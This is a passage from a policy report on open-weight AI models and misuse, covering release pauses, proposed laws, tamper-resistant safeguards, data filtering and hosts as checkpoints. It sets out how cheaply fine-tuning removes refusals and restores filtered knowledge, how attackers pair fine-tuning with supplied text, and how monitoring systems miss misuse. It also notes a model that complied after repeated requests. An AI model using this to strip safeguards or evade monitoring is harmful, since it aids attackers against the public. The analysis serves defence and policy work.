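Stolen weights may not spread as widely as published ones. A government that steals a model may keep it secret to preserve its advantage, while a criminal might sell it or post it online. A secret theft is harder to prepare for than an open release, because defenders may not know that an attacker has the model. After an open release, they know what attackers can download and can test it themselves.

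### Rules and company decisions at the end of 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said the company would also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic can pause releases partly because it keeps its weights private. It can give a few users access to a model, study what they do, and widen or withdraw access later.

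A company that delays pretraining on its own may achieve little. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate doesn't cover the release pause, which could help defenders more if it keeps a dangerous ability from attackers while Anthropic improves its filters.

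Members of the US Congress have proposed making such decisions compulsory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on release, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice as long as open-weight models currently take to match closed ones at hacking.

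An approval rule would give the government the authority it lacked when CAISI assessed Kimi K3, at least over American companies. But most leading open-weight models come from China, and an American regulator can't stop a company in Beijing from releasing weights. It could restrict American businesses that host or use the weights, which might reduce the model's commercial appeal without keeping it from attackers.

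China's government could act before a developer publishes a model's weights. On 16 October, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. Even a simplified licence could let officials examine a model before its release.

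Beijing may not want to use that power often. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in 2026. The commerce ministry has also promised that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, though it says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, which would cover the published weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

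## Can a developer make open weights expensive to repurpose?

A developer can make some kinds of repurposing many times more expensive, but on the small models researchers have tested, it still costs less than $100 in chip time. The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that the model never learns it. Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, or train its safeguards to survive later fine-tuning. All three work better on knowledge of a narrow field than on a skill like hacking.

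### A way to judge success

Multiplying a very low price by ten still gives a low price. Weakening a model's refusals can cost less than $0.20, so a safeguard that is ten times as hard to remove might add less than $2. A better test is to compare the repurposing cost with the creation cost, before and after the measure:

share = repurposing cost ÷ creation cost

This is the inverse of the earlier ratio. At a share of 100%, an attacker would save nothing by starting from the published weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning to decide which attackers a safeguard should stop. It assumes that nobody will spend a large fraction of the pretraining compute on an attack, because anyone who could spend that much could train a model without safeguards instead.

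The share is easy to estimate when the attacker fine-tunes all of a model's weights on similar chips. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens in both cases, so most of the terms cancel:

share ≈ fine-tuning tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

This leaves out the cost of finding suitable data, which can be much larger than the cost of the chips. The absolute price also matters, because it determines which attackers can pay. A share of 0.1% of the training cost is $50 for a model that cost $50,000 to train, but $490,000 for one that cost as much as Grok 4.

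### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning means training a finished model to do badly on one subject while keeping its other abilities. A common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal processing of text about the unwanted subject. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested the result on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 64.9% on average.

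Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, TAR, is designed to prepare the model for such attacks. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard, simulates a short fine-tuning attack on it, and measures how much of the unwanted knowledge returns. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, while a second objective preserves the model's ordinary abilities. For the biosecurity safeguard, the researchers repeated this cycle 750 times.

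In 2024, the results looked like a major advance. Across 26 kinds of attack, most of them 500 steps (updates of the weights) long, average accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose only to 35.2%. But the method reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

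Other researchers later found such safeguards less durable than first reported. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautions against relying too heavily on them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside teams test it.

A developer has to choose which attacks to train against, and an attacker can then use a different one. Research teams also test their defences in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

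Some newer unlearning methods aren't designed to make open weights expensive to repurpose. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents one that full fine-tuning can undo. A developer can reapply it after a customer fine-tunes the model, but only if the developer still controls the weights.

### Deep Ignorance

Filtering the training data avoids the need to remove knowledge later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. To measure dangerous expertise indirectly, they used WMDP-Bio, a public test whose questions cover related but fairly harmless knowledge.

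The filter has two stages. A program first looks for terms from a blocklist, and more than 90% of documents pass because they contain too few to be flagged. A small language model then screens the flagged documents to determine which to exclude. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of those in the main part of pretraining.

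The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions, and when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability on tests of other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the biology knowledge, although it quickly undid an alternative safeguard added after training.

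They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted substantially, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards.

As a share of pretraining, however, the attack was tiny:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%.

Enough fine-tuning to undo many earlier safeguards, 300 steps of the same size, would be about 0.002% of pretraining. Filtering therefore raised the share about 30-fold, to around one part in 1,800. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the chip time for one such attack at about $50. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it at about $200, which is closer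 to the cost of all four attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran. At the same share, an attack of this kind on a model like GLM-5, whose pretraining cost an estimated $15 million, would cost around $8,000.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. That is about four times what the chip time for pretraining one of their models cost, at the prices used earlier, but only about 1.3% of the estimate for GLM-5. An attacker who has collected the data once can also use it on any number of models.

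### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A search engine could supply such text automatically.

In reply, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a single fact in a clear abstract. It is less reassuring if a model can combine many papers, explain them to a novice and help when an experiment fails, and models are getting better at all three.

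Another defence, circuit breaking, partly addresses this weakness by disrupting the model's internal processing of harmful text. Models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when given text containing the answer. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied that text.

O'Brien has since warned on LessWrong (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*) that filtering alone is not enough and that companies may be treating it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He thinks a lasting solution would have to stop a model from learning the dangerous knowledge later or reasoning about it in a prompt, and nobody yet knows how to do this.

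### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering training data changes with scale. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models have. They removed individual words and phrases, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than removing whole documents. Their largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

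The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, and an attacker can make up the difference with much less training. Restoring the filtered model's performance on medical text took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU. The fine-tuning needed to overcome each defence also fell with scale as a share of pretraining, although it fell more slowly for filtering.

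Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training models to be bad at medicine during pretraining. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, so that the model got worse at predicting it. They found that the models lost little general ability but got somewhat worse at the neighbouring subject of biology.

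In the largest model tested, with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This 20-fold increase raised the text needed from 0.0005% to only 0.01% of the roughly 20.6 billion tokens the model saw in pretraining. The cost of chip time rose from a fraction of a cent to about 3 cents. Restoring useful knowledge would probably cost more, because even after a longer attack, the model still did worse on medical questions than the model protected by filtering alone.

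The shares in these experiments, and in the protein study described below, are:

| Experiment | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps against earlier safeguards, at the step size used by O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 10 million | 0.002% |
| Longest attack on filtered models by O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 0.06% |
| Filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
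| Filtering and suppression, Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
| Filtering viral proteins, Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion | 0.4% |

The studies define a successful attack differently, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between them.

From Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model to their largest, the number of tokens needed to undo suppression rose about fivefold, but it fell as a share of pretraining tokens, which rose ninefold. Larger models may therefore cost more to repurpose in absolute terms while the gap between training and repurposing costs continues to widen.

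Developers could also keep dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with small add-on modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. During training, text on each subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the rest of the model. A developer could give trusted scientists the full model and publish a version without the sensitive modules.

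In tests at several model sizes, removing a module worked about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data, and it was much cheaper than training a separate filtered model for each group of users. When half the training data had no subject labels, the modules worked better than filtering, which let many unlabelled documents through. However, Roland and colleagues tested fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, and expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover some of the lost ability.

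### Biological models without virus data

Some developers already filter the training data for specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

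To test how well this works, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but barely affected performance on other proteins. When the models predicted the effects of mutations, increasing model size improved filtered models only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

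Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in chip time, about 0.25% to 0.4% of the pretraining compute. That is the highest share in the table, but almost any laboratory could afford it. Most of the relevant protein data are public, so the attacker also avoids the data costs that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would be an obstacle. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly found that the exclusions in a version of Evo 2 did not withstand brief fine-tuning.

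Maiwald and colleagues measured how well models handle viral proteins, which is not the same as measuring their ability to cause harm. They also found that removing data on one family of viruses had little effect on a model's performance on others. The models needed data from a particular family to become good at it. Restricting access to the most sensitive data could therefore make filtering more durable, at least for data that are not already public.

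### Why hacking is harder to filter out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and appear in a small fraction of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work the facts out. A model can be rude, however, without knowing any particular fact. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with such behaviour to avoid it.

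Hacking depends on knowledge too, but much of it is a skill that comes from ordinary programming. Finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much of the same skill as finding one to attack. A developer could filter descriptions of known attacks out of the training data, but removing the underlying skill would probably require removing so much code that the model became a poor programmer. Few companies would accept this, because coding is one of the main things their customers pay for.

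Pretraining filters also can't remove what a model learns afterwards, such as the skill at building exploits that GLM-5.3 gained in post-training.

Some experiments report success with cybersecurity, but their tests measure knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity research papers, left general programming code in the main training data, and measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model could do badly on both tests and still be able to attack a network. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

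### Which developers use these methods

Many developers filter their training data in some way. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the models with filtered data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the 2025 study, adds OpenAI's gpt-oss. But EleutherAI says none of the companies reporting safety filters describes its method, so outsiders can't tell how much dangerous knowledge the filters removed.

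Developers filter training data for different purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from a language model's training text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Anthropic has tested filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without a significant loss elsewhere. They did not test whether fine-tuning could reverse this, a question that matters less to a company that keeps its weights private.

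Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning are much rarer. In a review of leading developers' late-2025 models, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from advanced technology, found no such safeguards on the open-weight models of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in mid-2026, safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

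The computing cost of a filter is unlikely to be the main reason for this, since the one in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the cost of training. A bigger problem is that a developer has to decide what to exclude before pretraining starts and can't apply the filter to a finished model. Filtering can also make a model less useful to legitimate researchers, such as those who study viruses to develop vaccines.

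A filter also protects people only while the filtered model is clearly better than the unfiltered alternatives, because an attacker can choose whichever model is cheapest to repurpose.

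## Can fine-tuning services, hosts and platforms act as checkpoints?

Companies that fine-tune, host or share models can stop some misuse, mainly by people who lack the skill or hardware to do the work themselves. Their control is strongest when they keep the weights, as OpenAI and Google do when customers fine-tune their closed models. If a company refuses to fine-tune or host an open-weight model, the customer can take the same files to another company.

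A repurposed model may pass through several companies on its way to users. One may fine-tune it, another may run it, and others may let strangers download it or sell an app built on it. The four tests of a control point give different results at each step:

| Step | Few actors | Visible | Necessary | Hard to route around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a closed model | Yes | Yes. The provider sees the data and all later use | Only for changing that model | No. Open-weight models are an alternative |
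| Fine-tuning an open-weight model through a service | No | Only until the customer leaves | No | No |
| Hosting a very large open-weight model | Partly. Many companies rent out suitable chips | Partly. Some hosts see requests, others only see busy machines | For most users, until a smaller model is good enough | Partly. Customers can change host or country |
| Sharing modified models | Yes. A few sites dominate | Yes. The pages are public | No, but casual users depend on it | Partly. Users can upload the files elsewhere |
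| Selling an app | No | Yes. Apps have to attract customers | Only for people who can't run a model | Partly. Sellers can move abroad |

### When the provider keeps the weights

To fine-tune a closed model, a customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants. The provider trains a modified copy, keeps it on its own servers and sells the customer access. This lets the provider inspect the examples, test the modified model, monitor its use and shut it down.

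According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, the company tests each modified model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and instructions for illegal acts. It blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail, and tells the customer which categories caused the problem. Naming the categories helps an honest business fix its data, but it also gives an attacker feedback. No category deals specifically with hacking or biological weapons, though the one on illegal acts could cover both. The service accepts as few as ten training examples, which was enough to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

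Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that defences which judge training examples or answers one at a time are fundamentally limited in how well they can prevent misuse. Providers can supplement these defences with other information, such as the customer's identity and past activity.

Providers also limit the danger by choosing which models to offer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists what nine leading developers made available in July. With later details from OpenAI and Google, the list looks like this:

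| Developer | Closed models that customers can fine-tune | Models with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, for existing customers only | gpt-oss |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and three 2.5 models | Gemma family |
| Meta | None listed | Llama family |
| xAI | None listed | An older Grok model |
| Alibaba | None listed | Most Qwen models, but not the best one |
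| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | None listed | Their most capable models |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't offer their best models for fine-tuning. The only Anthropic model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. An attacker would start with a much better model by downloading GLM-5.3 than by fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4.1, and wouldn't have to pass any checks. The safeguards on fine-tuning services may therefore prevent little harm even if they work well.

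OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job after 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down eight days later, along with every model customers have fine-tuned from them, although some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep theirs running. One company can thus withdraw a whole family of modified models.

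Google now lets customers fine-tune Gemini 3.5 Flash with reinforcement learning, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. The customer supplies tasks and a way of scoring the answers. Gemini attempts the tasks, and Google's system adjusts an adapter to make high-scoring answers more likely. Google runs the finished model and charges 1.5 times the normal price for using it.

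Reinforcement learning is harder to check than training on examples. The model produces its own attempts, so the customer doesn't have to upload any harmful answers. Google would have to judge the tasks and the scoring method instead. It could also test the resulting model, as OpenAI does. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google has safety measures for ordinary fine-tuning. Google's guide to its reinforcement learning service doesn't describe any, though the service may have some.

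### When the customer takes the result away

Tinker is a fine-tuning service for open-weight models from Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, customers write the training instructions in a few lines of Python, and Tinker allocates the chips, schedules the work and saves the results. At its launch in 2025, it could fine-tune models as large as Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen. Early users included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, whose projects included proving theorems and reasoning about chemistry.

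Tinker uses LoRA, so it produces a small adapter that the customer can download. In the earlier example of LoRA, the adapter had 0.16% as many numbers as the block of weights it corrected. At that ratio, an adapter for a 32-billion-parameter model has about 51 million numbers and is about 100 megabytes, small enough to send over a messaging app. Anyone who combines it with the public weights has the modified model. Thinking Machines can refuse a customer or inspect the training data, but it can't recall an adapter once the customer has downloaded it.

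Tinker mostly sells convenience. Customers can also do without it, since fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on a rented server costs a few dollars. The large cloud companies offer similar services. Amazon's list of supported models includes seven from Meta's Llama family, and Google Cloud lets customers either train an adapter or adjust all the weights, according to its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

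Fine-tuning services have more influence over very large models, because of the memory these models need. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need

2.8 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 45 terabytes,

which is the memory of about 156 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The arithmetic itself is trivial. If the model uses 104 billion parameters for each token, training it on 10 million tokens takes about 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or seven H100 chip-hours at 25% utilisation. LoRA removes most of the extra memory, but the customer still needs enough chips to hold the weights and the expertise to make them work together. A service that provides both can insist on checks. This only stops people who would struggle to set up a cluster of their own.

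### The hardware behind Kimi K3

The weights of Kimi K3, the model in this example, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to its Hugging Face page. That is more than the 1.4 terabytes estimated earlier because some parts of the model use more than four bits per parameter, which brings the average to about 4.5. The chips' memory has to hold both the weights and the text that the model is processing for each user.

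Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, calculates that eight of Nvidia's B200 chips fall about 25 gigabytes short. Eight of the newer B300s have enough memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a popular program for running models, calls even this a bare fit and recommends at least 16 chips for anyone using B200s. The options in November 2026 were roughly these:

| Chips | Total memory (GB) | Left over after loading the weights (GB) | Rental price per hour |
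|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 1,536 | None | Does not fit |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 | 743 | $54 |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 | 1,511 | – |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 | 999 | $70 |

The prices are Spheron's lowest, for chips the company can take back at short notice. At about $54 an hour, a month of continuous use costs almost $39,000.

Most users therefore buy access from a company that runs the model for many customers at once. On the day Moonshot released the weights, seven providers were already selling access through OpenRouter (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. At that price, 100,000 tokens of output a day costs $1.50, plus a charge for input. One hour on a private cluster would cost 36 times as much as that day's output.

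A private cluster can be expensive even when it is busy. Lambda, another company that rents out chips, ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at a time. The model read about 1,190 tokens a second and wrote 298. At Moonshot's prices, an hour of this work would cost

(1,190 × 3,600 × $3 + 298 × 3,600 × $15) ÷ 1 million ≈ $29,

which is about half the price of renting the eight B300s. Better software would narrow the difference. vLLM tripled Kimi K3's writing speed for a single user by adding a small model that drafts several tokens at once for Kimi K3 to check.

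These costs stop hobbyists, but not determined criminals, from running the model. The day after Kimi K3's release, Hyperstack had it working on 32 H100s at $64 an hour, even though the H100 was not on the list of supported chips. The model answered its first requests 11 minutes after the software started. An attacker who wanted to run the model privately could rent such a cluster for an afternoon for a few hundred dollars.

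A user on Hugging Face has proposed a cheaper method, which keeps most of the weights in the ordinary memory of a second-hand server. The server has to read the active parameters for each token, about 52 gigabytes if there are 104 billion of them at four bits each. The suggested machine could read at most about 410 gigabytes a second, so it would produce no more than eight tokens a second if everything came from ordinary memory. That is too slow for a business, but a patient individual might accept it, since it adds up to almost 700,000 tokens a day.

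### Moonshot's terms for resellers

A developer that releases weights can still use a licence to influence the companies that host them. Moonshot AI allows anyone to use, modify and sell Kimi K3, but the licence sets a condition for "Model as a Service" businesses, which let others use or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have had revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use Kimi K3 or a modified version commercially.

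It does not cover companies that only pass requests on to another host, or products that use the model only within particular features. A company can also use Kimi K3 internally, or through one of Moonshot's certified partners, without an agreement. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name prominently.

Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore choose which large companies host its model, so it has more influence after release than most open-weight developers. For example, it could require those hosts to screen requests for signs of misuse.

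The published licence has no such requirement, beyond a general duty to obey the law. Its purpose seems commercial. The licence for Moonshot's previous generation, Kimi K2, only required large businesses to display the model's name, and the new one adds a way to collect money from resellers. Unlike Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, the new Moonshot licence doesn't require a security review even from the largest hosts, and hosts below $20 million don't have to sign anything.

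### Smaller models and the hosts' influence

Hosts can act as a checkpoint only while the model somebody wants is too large to run at home. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, says most teams don't need the largest models. It argues that Qwen3-32B can do most of the work they use Kimi K2.6 for, at an eighth of the hardware cost, on a single H100 at $2 an hour. This is a sales pitch about ordinary office and coding work, so it doesn't show that a small model can match a large one at building exploits. But models smaller than Qwen3-32B can run on a gaming card without a host.

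Judging by the lags measured earlier, hosts have some influence over a new capability for roughly two to ten months, with a midpoint of six. The best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the frontier, and models that fit on a gaming card are 10 to 14 months behind. In the period between, most people who want the capability without a closed model's safeguards have to rent computers, but afterwards they can use their own. The two lags come from different measurements, so the real period could be longer or shorter for a particular skill.

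### Customer checks and monitoring in the cloud

A host that sells access to a model handles every question and answer, so it can screen them much as a closed developer does. A host that rents out chips normally sees only that a customer's machines are busy. Goemans and colleagues discuss three ways chip providers could look for misuse, but have doubts about all of them.

One proposal would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Verification would discourage some criminals and help the police after an attack. Critics argue that it conflicts with privacy law and other regulations. It would also need wide adoption, since customers can move to a company that doesn't check. The American rule on remote access already gives data centres a reason to know their largest Chinese customers, but its limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far more than the 32 that Kimi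 K3 runs on.

Cloud companies could also monitor content. An automated system would scan selected customers' requests and keep a record only when it found strong signs of a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Goemans and colleagues think this could work for companies that run the model themselves. Monitoring customers who run their own software on rented chips is much harder, and might require advances in confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even from the owner of the machine. Even then, they question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. It would also remove the privacy that attracts some customers to open-weight models.

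The least intrusive option is to watch how much computing power a customer uses and when. Searching a large body of code for flaws might show up as a burst of activity. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse will stand out for long, because more and more legitimate work also uses a lot of computing power. An attack as cheap as the $46 one in AISI's simulation would not stand out at all.

False alarms are a problem for any such system because serious misuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host handles 10 million conversations a day and that ten of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag

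9 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Staff would have to read more than 1,000 flagged conversations to find each dangerous one, and nearly all the people whose conversations they read would be innocent. Suppose an unusual burst of computing accompanies half of the dangerous conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. If staff read only the flagged conversations that coincide with such a burst, they would read four or five dangerous conversations and about 100 harmless ones. They could manage that work and would intrude on far fewer people, but they would miss more than half of the misuse.

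This is why Goemans and colleagues think the three methods are most promising together. A suspicious request together with a burst of computing could justify a closer look, unless the activity fits a verified customer's known business. They add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether this is commercially, technically and legally feasible. Cloud companies would also have to coordinate, or attackers could spread their work among several of them.

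### Sexual deepfakes and the sites that share them

Image models are much smaller than Kimi K3, so anyone with a good gaming graphics card can adapt one at home to make sexual deepfakes of a particular person. Fine-tuning services and cloud hosts have little influence over this, while the sites where people publish the results have more.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, examined public records from two model-hosting sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. It found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that imitate identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the variants. Some targets were celebrities, and others were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

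Many of the variants were LoRA adapters, which can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes to make on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Users downloaded each variant about 430 times on average, so for every person who fine-tuned a model, hundreds may have only had to download it from a website. Some downloads will be repeats, and the figures don't show how many images people made. Not every variant was for sexual images, although many of the descriptions signalled that purpose. The study also couldn't count models that people kept private or traded in closed groups.

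Payment companies had more effect on Civitai than researchers' criticism did. In May 2025, Civitai's card processor cut it off because of its sexual content. The same month, Civitai banned models and images of real people, citing payment companies' demands and new laws. A few firms handle most card payments, and a site that depends on subscriptions can't easily replace them, so they can force changes within days that might take a legislature years.

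Some of the banned models soon reappeared. In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Removing a model from a popular site still makes it harder for casual users to find, but it doesn't delete other copies. Pressure from payment companies is also imprecise, because they object to whole categories of content that they consider risky for their business, which can include legal material made by consenting adults. The people affected have no say in these decisions and often can't appeal them. Sites that charge nothing or accept cryptocurrency can ignore the payment companies.

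Closed models can cause the same harm. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade for current harms, and its reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to "nudify" others, including children. But xAI can restrict image editing for all of its users at once, whereas Civitai could only stop offering further downloads.

The European Union has banned nudification apps. The ban took effect on 2 December and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the EU added the ban to the AI Act in July through a package of amendments. DeepNude, the 2019 example from Varshney and colleagues, was a nudification app.

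An app has to advertise and usually take payments, so authorities can find it and put pressure on the companies it depends on. Sellers outside Europe will be harder to stop, and a ban on apps does little to stop someone running a downloaded model at home. But a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate is more likely to use an app than to install an image model and collect training pictures. Removing the easy option should therefore prevent more harm here than it would with cyberattacks, where one skilled person with a private copy can do great damage.

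## What can be done in the months before a capability spreads?

Defenders can use those months to repair software flaws, protect important systems and prepare to limit the damage from attacks. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, defenders had less than five months before anyone could download a model with similar skill at building exploits. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed hundreds of flaws in the first month, while volunteers who maintain other widely used software struggled to keep up. Some defences against biological attack take longer to put in place than the months available.

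### Buying time

Helen Toner, a policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that falling costs make it much harder to contain a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack an electricity grid, than to track the frontier. In her analogy, if nuclear bombs needed less uranium each year, inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

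Control took sustained effort even where a physical bottleneck existed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that enforcing nuclear non-proliferation required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military confrontation.

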